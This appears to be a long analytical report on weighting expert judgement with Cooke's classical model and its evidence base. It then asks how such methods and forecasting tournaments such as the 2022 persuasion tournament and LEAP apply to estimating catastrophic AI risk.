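Suppose A wants more influence and halves the width of every range to look better informed, answering 7%, 10% and 15% on the target question. If A's real beliefs are roughly bell-shaped, A should expect about four true answers in ten to fall outside the narrowed ranges, instead of one. With counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, rather than the 1, 4, 4 and 1 produced by honest ranges, the calibration score drops to 0.10, while the information score rises only from 1.46 to 2.05. The product of the two scores falls from 1.2 to about 0.2.

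The model also penalizes very wide ranges, which lower the information score and, with enough seed questions, the calibration score. An expert whose ranges contain the true answer to all thirty seed questions gets a calibration score of only about 0.10, because a calibrated expert would miss about three.

Cooke proved a general version of this. The weight is an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, which means that in the long run experts get their highest expected weight only by stating what they really believe. In a lecture reprinted in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis* (Hanea, Nane and colleagues, 2021), he put it as "He who wants power must be honest". The proof needs the cut-off. One way to see why is that the information score has no upper limit, so without a cut-off an expert could in principle make up for terrible calibration by giving extremely narrow ranges.

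The guarantee holds only in the long run, and ten seed questions are too few. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) notes critics' point that the calibration score is not itself a proper scoring rule. This is compatible with Cooke's claim, which is about the whole weight, including the cut-off, when there are many questions. A more practical problem is that the incentive to be honest works through the seed questions. An expert with an agenda who can tell which questions are seeds could answer those honestly and slant their answer to the target question, and nobody would find out if the true answer never became known. Mixing seed and target questions in random order makes this harder, although experts will often recognise a question about a past event as a seed.

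### Choosing the cut-off

The proof requires a cut-off α but doesn't determine its value, so the analyst tries several. She starts with every expert included, then raises α past one calibration score at a time, dropping the lowest-scoring remaining expert at each step. Each time, she scores the combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cut-off that gives this virtual expert the highest product of calibration and information.

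The example has three options: all three experts, A and C, or C alone. For C alone, the product of the calibration and information scores is 0.12. The combination of A and C has an information score of about 0.72 on the target question. If that is typical of the seed questions, the pair beats C alone when its calibration score is above about 0.16. To calculate that score, the analyst has to check which of the combination's bins each seed question's true answer fell in.

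She could instead search for the weights that give the best combined score, with no cut-off. Cooke tried this on real data and found that the resulting weights generally didn't reflect how well individual experts had done. He rejected the approach because it would make an expert's influence look haphazard and would encourage people to game the system.

The optimised cut-off often gives a weight of zero to experts with good scores, which upsets panels and the people who commission them. Cooke replies that a smaller group already captures what those experts contributed. The zero-weighted experts' quantiles also help to set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and colleagues describe, only two experts had any weight in the final combination, but deleting a third, whose weight was zero, lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

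The procedure doesn't always find the best combination of experts. In a defence study with 13 seed questions, three experts tied for the highest possible calibration score, 0.928, so no cut-off could separate them. Combining all three gave worse results than the analysts got after removing one.

### One weight for everything, or one per question

The weights described so far are global, meaning that an expert's weight is the same for every target question. Item weights replace the expert's average information score with their score on each question, so experts can lower their weight on questions they know little about by giving a wide range.

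Suppose that on a second target question A is unsure and answers 2%, 30% and 80%, while C knows the subject and answers 5%, 10% and 20%. Global weighting still gives A 89% of the weight, while item weighting gives A 7% and C 93%.

Item weights are attractive if experts know the limits of their knowledge. Cooke reports only anecdotal evidence that item weights do better than global weights as experts get more training in giving probabilities. Hanea and colleagues report that item weights had the higher combined score in 41% of cases in the Delft database of past studies. Item weights also weaken the incentive to be honest. A well-calibrated expert can gain influence over a target question by narrowing their range on it, without lowering their calibration score, which comes only from the seed questions.

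### Why ten seed questions are so few

The chi-squared distribution describes the statistic accurately only when N is large. With ten questions there are only 286 possible sets of counts, so the p-value changes in jumps. The best counts, 1, 4, 4 and 1, score 0.83, because a score of 1 would require half an answer in each outer bin. At least twenty questions are needed for that share to be a whole answer and a score of 1 to be possible.

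The exact p-value is the total probability of all sets of counts at least as far from p. The approximation scored A too low, at 0.68 instead of 0.93, and B too high, at 0.0001 instead of about 0.00003. The error hardly matters in this example, since correcting it would raise A's weight only from 89% to 90%. It matters more when an expert's score is close to the cut-off. In Calleo's simulations with ten independent seed questions, 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, where an accurate test would give 5%.

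Luck is a bigger problem than the approximation. Hanea and colleagues construct two experts who give identical 90% ranges on ten questions and differ only in that one expert's median exactly equals the true answer on four of them. The method counts those four answers in the lower bin, so that expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Because weights are proportional to the scores, the second expert would get about twice the weight, yet Hanea and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't read much into differences between scores above about 0.05. They recommend at least 15 seed questions when the workshop lasts a day or more and there are no more than 35 target questions. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten.

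Adding seed questions helps less when their answers are correlated. Suppose all ten laboratory courses took place at one university with unusually able students. Every expert would then guess too low on most of the questions and look badly calibrated because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations with strong dependence of this kind, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten seed questions. The share rose to 68% with a hundred, because the test treats the questions as independent. The standard software lets analysts reduce N by hand to correct for this, and Calleo derives how far to reduce it. For three social-science studies, his baseline estimate is that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

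Other researchers have looked for a better test. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) introduces one based on an exact distribution. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compare five measures of statistical accuracy.

### Chemical plants, reactors and volcanoes

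After a 1976 accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, contaminated a large area with dioxin, Europe introduced rules on dangerous plants. The Dutch government, which lacked failure data for many of the risks, funded a project on expert judgement in the late 1980s. The project compared the classical model with a Bayesian method and with paired comparisons, in which experts say only which of two failures is more likely. At the European Space Agency, four experts assessed a propulsion system and answered 13 seed questions. The classical model did well, and the project team called the Bayesian method's performance "downright poor". At one company, the analysts rushed their explanation of the quantiles, left the experts to fill in the forms alone, and got back only two forms, one of which was unusable.

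The method was then tested mainly in nuclear safety. In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident. For one set of questions, on how fast airborne particles settle on surfaces, the optimised weights relied entirely on one of the eight international experts. With equal weights, all the combined medians were below the measured values, which Cooke said would have led to much more optimistic predictions of an accident's consequences. The American sponsors had difficulty accepting the result from the optimised weights, while the European sponsors authorised performance weights for the uncertainty analysis.

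Because of disputes like this, Cooke and Goossens want everyone involved to agree on the method before seeing its results. Anyone who later rejects the outcome then has to show that the method violated a scientific requirement.

In 1976, scientists argued in the press about whether a volcano on Guadeloupe would erupt dangerously, and their advice lost credibility. Willy Aspinall, who was there, proposed using the classical model in such crises in a 1994 paper with Gordon Woo. A leading Italian volcanologist dismissed the idea. In 1995, a volcano on Montserrat became active after more than 350 years of dormancy, and two groups of scientists began to give the authorities conflicting advice. Aspinall persuaded them to express their forecasts as probabilities and used the classical model to combine them, with wider ranges where they disagreed more. The volcanologists made more than eighty such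 forecasts over two decades.

By 2006 analysts had used the method with 45 expert panels, in which 521 experts gave about 67,000 probability distributions. Nearly three quarters of those distributions came from nuclear studies and studies of volcanoes and dams.

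## Whether performance weighting works, and whether AI risk could use it

Performance weighting takes much more work than a plain average, so it is worth using only if its answers are noticeably better. The true answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers have had to test the method on the seed questions.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to sheep disease. Each study had a panel of 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on calibration multiplied by information. On average the score was 3.36 times as high.

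That comparison favours performance weights, because the analyst picks the cut-off that scores best on those same questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%. With ten seed questions there are 45 ways to choose eight, and they averaged over all of them. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But the average advantage fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

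All of that remaining advantage came from the information score. On the held-out questions, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights and about double the information score. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found the same pattern across 49 studies with 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies, with an average advantage of 1.63, but their mean calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range, so performance weighting mostly gives narrower ranges with modestly worse calibration.

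Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two vaccine budgets may prefer the narrower range, but someone who uses the upper limit to plan for the worst case, as many AI risk assessors do, might prefer the wider range that equal weights give.

### Does it get closer to the truth?

Performance weighting was built to maximise the combined score, so a different measure is a useful check. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the medians were from the true values. Averaging the experts' medians gave 1.65 times as much error as performance weighting. They describe this as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a 39% reduction.

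Most of that improvement comes from combining the experts' full distributions rather than from the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave 1.46 times the error of combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. Dividing the earlier ratio by this one shows that equal weights had an error only about 13% larger than performance weights. These figures also appear to come from the same questions that set the weights, which would make performance weighting look better than it is.

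The larger gain comes from combining experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians, as one seed question shows. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their medians was 533. When the analysts combined the full distributions, the median was close to 200 with either set of weights. One expert's very high estimate raises the average of medians, but mostly stretches the upper tail of a combined distribution.

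The benefit of performance weighting also varies a lot between panels, and it is small when a panel has no good expert to give the weight to. In the 49 studies, the average advantage in the combined score was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was below.

### Clemen's test and the ones that followed

In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would still win on questions that hadn't been used to set them. According to Colson and Cooke, he took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights won in nine of the studies. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about one time in five, so his result didn't settle the question.

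Cooke objects that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads an 80% chance and the other gave it 20%. They fit the data equally well, so they get equal weight and the combination correctly gives 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining data favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination's probability for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores the combination on the tail she removed. Removing a head causes the opposite swing, so the combination is penalised whichever result she removes.

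The objection is sound. In this example, holding out two questions at a time reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so Colson and Cooke's count of 26 wins may slightly understate how well performance weighting does.

Other teams got mixed results. Lin and Cheng, using Clemen's approach, found that performance weights did significantly better in 28 studies, but found no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and found that performance weights did significantly better. The true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions repeatedly reuse the same 62 studies, so their large number adds little evidence.

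On a measure that averages over all sizes of split, the advantage of performance weighting was 2.25 in Eggstaff's data and 1.32 in the newer studies. Colson and Cooke point out that Eggstaff's data included more studies with many seed questions. Their results also suggest that a few seed questions aren't enough. When they set the weights with only 20% to 40% of the questions, usually two to four, performance weights had no statistically significant advantage.

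Cooke co-wrote both newer analyses. The data are public, so researchers with no stake in the method could repeat the analyses, and it would be worth doing.

### Are some experts better, or just luckier?

About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Weighting experts by their scores would be pointless if the scores differed only by luck.

Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, scrambled the answers within expert panels to test whether the experts differed only by luck. They built an imaginary expert by taking a randomly chosen panel member's answer to each seed question. They built the next one the same way from the remaining answers, and continued until they had used them all. If the real experts differed only by luck, a real panel should look like a scrambled one.

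They made 1,000 scrambled panels for each of 44 studies. In 37 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of more than half of the scrambled panels. In 16 studies it was higher than that of more than 95% of them, which luck alone would produce in about two studies. The best expert also tended to be better, and the worst expert worse, in the real panels than in the scrambled ones. When Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on 49 studies, they estimated that luck might be enough to explain the results in about a fifth of them.

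So the differences are usually real, but the test can't rule out an expert "having a good day", which Marti and colleagues count among the random influences they want to exclude. Scrambling mixes the answers question by question, so an expert who was tired or careless for the whole session would still stand out. The test shows that differences persist from one seed question to the next in a single sitting. That supports weighting the target answers from the same sitting, if the questions are alike, but not giving an expert the same weight on next year's panel.

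### Are expert risk estimates measurements at all?

A more basic objection is that no weighting method can help if experts can't estimate the risk. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed the evidence on expert estimates of major accidents and concluded that these estimates are not fit to be used as "truth-engines".

An expert might forecast better than other people by having information that others lack, by understanding the causes, or by being good at forecasting in general. For major accidents, experts can't have much more information than others because there are too few past events to learn from. General skill may exist, but we can only identify people who have it by their record, and nobody has much of a record on rare accidents. Experts also get no feedback. For example, some safety standards set target failure rates so low that nobody could demonstrate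 that a system meets them, so the people who estimate those rates never find out if they were right.

Rae and Alexander think experts may still deserve special standing where the mechanism is local and well understood. For example, predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond. Similarly, a virologist's estimate of how often novices ruin a cell culture deserves more trust than her estimate of whether a terrorist group would try to make a virus.

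Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that seed questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could get more weight than an overconfident specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to capture calibration, and that there is no reason to think it won't carry over to the target questions. But there is rarely direct evidence that it does, because the answers to the target questions stay unknown.

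Defenders of elicitation can point out that the alternative is usually unaided judgement. A company that releases an AI model has judged the risk acceptable, even if nobody wrote down a number. Like an elicited estimate, that judgement rests on few past events and no feedback, but it leaves no record that others can check. Rae and Alexander accept part of this argument, since they think careful questioning improves estimates and averaging several experts almost always beats picking one.

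This is a good reason to elicit estimates, but it doesn't fully answer their complaint. People trust a probability from a formal procedure more than a manager's hunch, even when both rest on the same thin evidence. They call this probative blindness, meaning that an activity reassures people without telling them much about safety. Performance weights could make this worse, because a figure such as "89% of the weight" looks precise. Regulators also have an alternative besides unaided judgement. They can require safeguards whenever a model passes a certain test, without needing anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

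### Seed questions for AI

No published AI risk assessment appears to weight its experts by their answers to seed questions. The closest work, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. The panel got 85.85% right with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty, while weighting the models by simple accuracy gave around 85.1%. But the paper's seed questions were of the same kind as its target questions, which isn't possible in AI risk.

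Questions about AI that resolve within months are easy to write, but most of them concern benchmark scores, incident counts or spending, whereas risk assessments need to estimate rare harms with no precedent.

An analyst could test experts with benchmark scores, for example by asking what percentage of a set of hacking tasks the best model released by March will complete. Good answers would show that an expert follows the field and knows how uncertain its pace is. That is useful if the target question is when models will reach some capability, but not if it depends on understanding what criminals would do with that capability. On a panel about engineered viruses, these questions could shift weight from the virologist to someone who follows AI releases closely, which is the kind of problem Bolger and Rowe worry about.

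Incident counts are closer to harm, but public databases depend on what journalists choose to cover, and most of the incidents in them are common, small harms such as scams. It would be better to ask experts to forecast the largest reported loss from AI-assisted fraud in the next quarter, because that tests whether they can judge extreme cases. Spending questions test financial knowledge. Spending has little to do with harm except that it affects how quickly companies can train larger models, so these questions are the easiest to leave out.

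The best sources of questions are experiments that researchers have started but not published. Before the results of the 2025 novice trial came out, a panel could have given ranges for how many people would finish each task. Forecasts at the time were far too high, so experts whose ranges included the true figure would have shown some understanding of how hard laboratory work is for beginners. That understanding matters directly for estimating the risk. The trial would have supplied dozens of questions, but they would all have depended on the same 153 people and the same judgement about difficulty.

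Analysts could also ask how safeguards perform, for example how long a company's staff will take to stop a training run in an unannounced drill. OpenAI's slow response to its September alert shows that the answer can surprise people. Only the companies could supply the answers, and they might not want to.

Questions about rare accidents in other industries deal with the right kind of event, but they test knowledge of those industries, and experts may remember the answers.

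All these questions cover the early links in a chain leading to harm. An analyst could match seed questions to links, weighting virologists by their answers on laboratory steps and security specialists by their answers on hacking. For the last links, such as whether anyone would release a virus and how many people would die, there is nothing comparable to ask about.

Performance weighting is also harder when probabilities are very small. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and the true chance of each is 1%. There is still about a 5% chance that none of the events happens, and the expert would then look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Answers to 15 seed questions can show which experts give sensible ranges for measurable quantities, but not which experts can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

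### Old seed questions go stale

The volcanologists on Montserrat could build a long record of forecasts because they were watching one volcano. If an AI panel took that long to build a record, it would be scoring its members on systems no longer in use. Even the novice trial was partly out of date when it was published.

Suppose an expert earned a high weight in 2025 by correctly predicting that chatbots would give novices little help. By late 2026, assessors also worry about agents that carry out long tasks on their own, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The expert's record shows skill at judging the older systems, but it may reflect only a habit of expecting little from AI, which might now lead to wrong forecasts. A benchmark can also stop being a useful source of questions once models score close to 100%, because everyone can then guess the next result.

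Using only recent questions has a different problem, which is that many of them would follow the same trend. If one new model is much better than expected, its scores will exceed the panel's ranges on several benchmarks at once. Because of the correlation problem that Calleo studied, twenty benchmark questions about the next six months might be only as informative as a handful of independent ones. Colson and Cooke's results suggest that a handful is too few for the weights to help.

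An AI risk panel trying the method should therefore write new seed questions each time, draw them from different kinds of evidence, and choose ones that resolve after the experts have answered. This adds little work if the panel is already meeting, and the analyst can then report the result with both performance weights and equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might use equal weights when performance weights do better on the questions used to set them but not on held-out questions. For AI, equal weights are the sensible default until a panel's performance weights have also done better on held-out questions.

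## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

A forecasting tournament uses a single set of questions, whereas Cooke's method scores experts on one set and uses the scores to weight their answers to another. Participants in a tournament all give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score each forecast once the outcomes are known. After enough questions, it becomes fairly clear who forecasts well.

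In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the best-known forecasting tournament, a four-year contest on geopolitical and economic questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers and won, beating even professional intelligence analysts (*Asking Better Questions*, 2023). They grouped the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams so they could improve each other's reasoning. Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which has applied the approach to AI risk.

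### Scoring a forecast

A tournament question needs a deadline and exact criteria for a yes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, as the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. A policymaker who wanted to know whether governments would intervene might well have counted it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) treats this as a general limit of tournaments, since questions clear enough to score rarely capture the messiness of real decisions.

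The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% therefore scores 0.955 and one of 8.6% scores 0.835, while someone who had shrugged and said 50% would have scored 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

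The Brier score is a proper scoring rule that rewards honesty on every single question, whereas Cooke's weights do so only in the long run. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports q. Her expected score is

0.3 × (q − 1)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

If she reports 30%, the last term is zero and her expected score is 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she reports 10% to look bold or 50% to look cautious.

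For rare events, misreporting a forecast barely worsens the expected score. In the same tournament, the two median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%. Someone who believes 3% but reports 0.38% worsens her expected score by only 0.0007. Even if somebody could score such forecasts, the score would give people very little reason to choose carefully between them.

### Questions that resolve too late

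Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, and most people making forecasts for 2100 won't live to see the result. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for such questions. Each forecaster gives her own probability and also predicts what other forecasters will say. The organisers can score that prediction as soon as everyone has answered. The hope is that other careful forecasters will give answers close to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth.

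Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts. A forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong therefore gets a bad score, unless she also predicts their answers well. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

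Another approach is to resolve a forecasting question by someone's opinion. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Members of a newer panel are asked when more than half of them will agree that it does. Forecasts can then be scored, but it is easy to mistake a forecast of what people will say about AI for a forecast about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake of this kind in its first report on the panel and corrected it after readers objected, according to the updates to its *Introducing LEAP*.

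### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' arguments. They could earn money for accurate near-term forecasts, high reciprocal scores and written reasons that helped other people. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

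These were the median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

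The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups' views closer, but neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing views on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

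Participants had more mundane explanations. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought 59 questions were too many for participants to persuade each other effectively. He would have preferred to debate a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass human level. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. Other participants, commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates reduced their motivation.

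The commenters also raise a problem with the expert sample. About half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from about 30 experts who were willing to spend months forecasting existential risks, and other AI experts might well have given a different number.

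The way researchers ask about small probabilities also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) notes that in a related survey of college graduates, estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between question formats. The estimates were much lower when respondents saw examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. Superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody had tested that when the tournament ran.

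People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. This pattern supports the lower estimates only if people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate over decades, and nobody knows whether they are.

### Why waiting won't settle it

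Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is either 0.38% or 3%, and considers the two equally likely. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is

(1 − 0.0038) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.027

Her confidence in the lower figure rises from 50% to 50.7%, after three quarters of a century.

She would need about 112 such results for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, because 1.027 multiplied by itself 112 times is roughly 20. The two groups would have to disagree in the same way about 112 independent risks, and none of the 112 events could happen. If the 3% figure were right, she would expect three or four of them to happen. A single event would favour the higher figure by about 8 to 1, but if that event were extinction, nobody would be alive to use the evidence.

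The calculation is much more useful for harms that people survive. If two groups disagree by the same factor about the yearly chance of many smaller accidents, one group's forecasts could prove measurably more accurate within a few years. That would show which group tends to overestimate or underestimate rare accidents, though not which is right about extinction.

### Three years later

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each deadline separately. The results for AI are bad for everyone, and worse for the superforecasters. Here are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

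| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because all of them reflect language models improving faster than expected. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the whole set a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' did. The fair likelihood ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single row, somewhere between 2 and 4. That is still far more than the 1.027 that survival to 2100 would provide.

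The experts' advantage on AI questions does not show that they are right about extinction. Across all resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Part of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore have come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

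The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found correlations close to zero between participants' near-term accuracy and their long-term risk estimates. An assessor who used only the most accurate forecasters' estimates of extinction risk would therefore get much the same spread of answers as from the whole group.

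Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Assessments that use forecasts of AI progress should therefore include a simple extrapolation for comparison.

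### A panel that answers repeatedly

A one-off tournament can't show how forecasters' views change as the facts change. In 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. About once a month, it puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compares their answers with those of members of the public. Some questions, such as those on cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, resolve every year and will build up a record of the panel's accuracy.

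In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that experts disagree a lot and that each is also unsure of their own answers. The disagreement and the individual uncertainty each account for about half of the total variation, and a median reported alone shows neither.

Panel members have shifted their views a little. One question asks them to rate how large AI's effect will be, on a scale that includes "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". Among experts who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because these are the same people, a change in who took part can't explain the rise.

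In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven catastrophe would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, although in 2022 they had been less pessimistic than experts about extinction. Forecasters most often expected the catastrophe to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

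The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. For this question, the experts answered under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

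| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the AI experts in the persuasion tournament put the risk by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular speed of progress. This is higher than the panel's 10% for the rapid scenario, even though AI progressed faster than most forecasts between the two studies. The simplest explanation is that different experts took part in the two studies.

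### How much of the gap comes from thresholds

The highest average probability of catastrophic harm in the MIT Delphi study was 21.5% by September 2030, for dangerous AI capabilities. This is about 20 to 270 times as high as the LEAP experts' figures for 2030, which are between 0.08% and 1%.

The events are very different, however. Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, whereas the Delphi threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. MIT FutureTech publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Experts had to rate a risk by whichever was worst, so a "total surveillance state" was catastrophic even if nobody died. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says its estimates are higher than the 2022 tournament's because its definition is looser.

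LEAP shows how much the choice of threshold can affect a forecast, because the same experts answered two versions of the question in one survey. For 2050, they gave 62% when the threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 1% to 5% when it was the death of 10% of humanity. Changing the threshold alone changed the answer by a factor of 12 to 62.

The comparison is rougher for dates near 2030. The experts put a quarter of the chance of a low-bar event before about 2031. If that quarter applies only to worlds in which the event happens by 2050, which seems the likelier reading, the overall chance is about 0.25 × 62%, or 15%. If it applies to all worlds, the chance is 25%.

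| Study and group | AI-caused event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | To 2030 | 0.01% |
| Persuasion tournament, AI experts | Over 10% of people die | To 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP, experts, slow to rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | To 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| MIT Delphi, highest of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | To September 2030 | 21.5% |
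| LEAP, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | To about 2031 | 15% to 25% |

The last two rows are about equal, so the difference in thresholds could account for nearly the whole gap. But some real disagreement probably remains. The Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times as high as LEAP's, so LEAP's experts would presumably have given a lower figure for the Delphi event. How much lower depends on whether they were mostly picturing a $100 billion cyberattack, which would count in both studies, or a train crash that kills 60 people, which would count only in LEAP.

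Two other differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. The Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. LEAP's question covers harm from AI of any kind, while the Delphi study's 21.5% is for one risk out of 24. Neither team could work out the size of these effects from its own data. Asking both panels the same question would cost little and would be more informative than any later adjustment of the results.

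### Conditional forecasts and causes

LEAP's slow and rapid figures are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome assuming that AI progress is slow or rapid. For 2050 and 2100, the estimate under rapid progress is five times the estimate under slow progress. This does not imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five.

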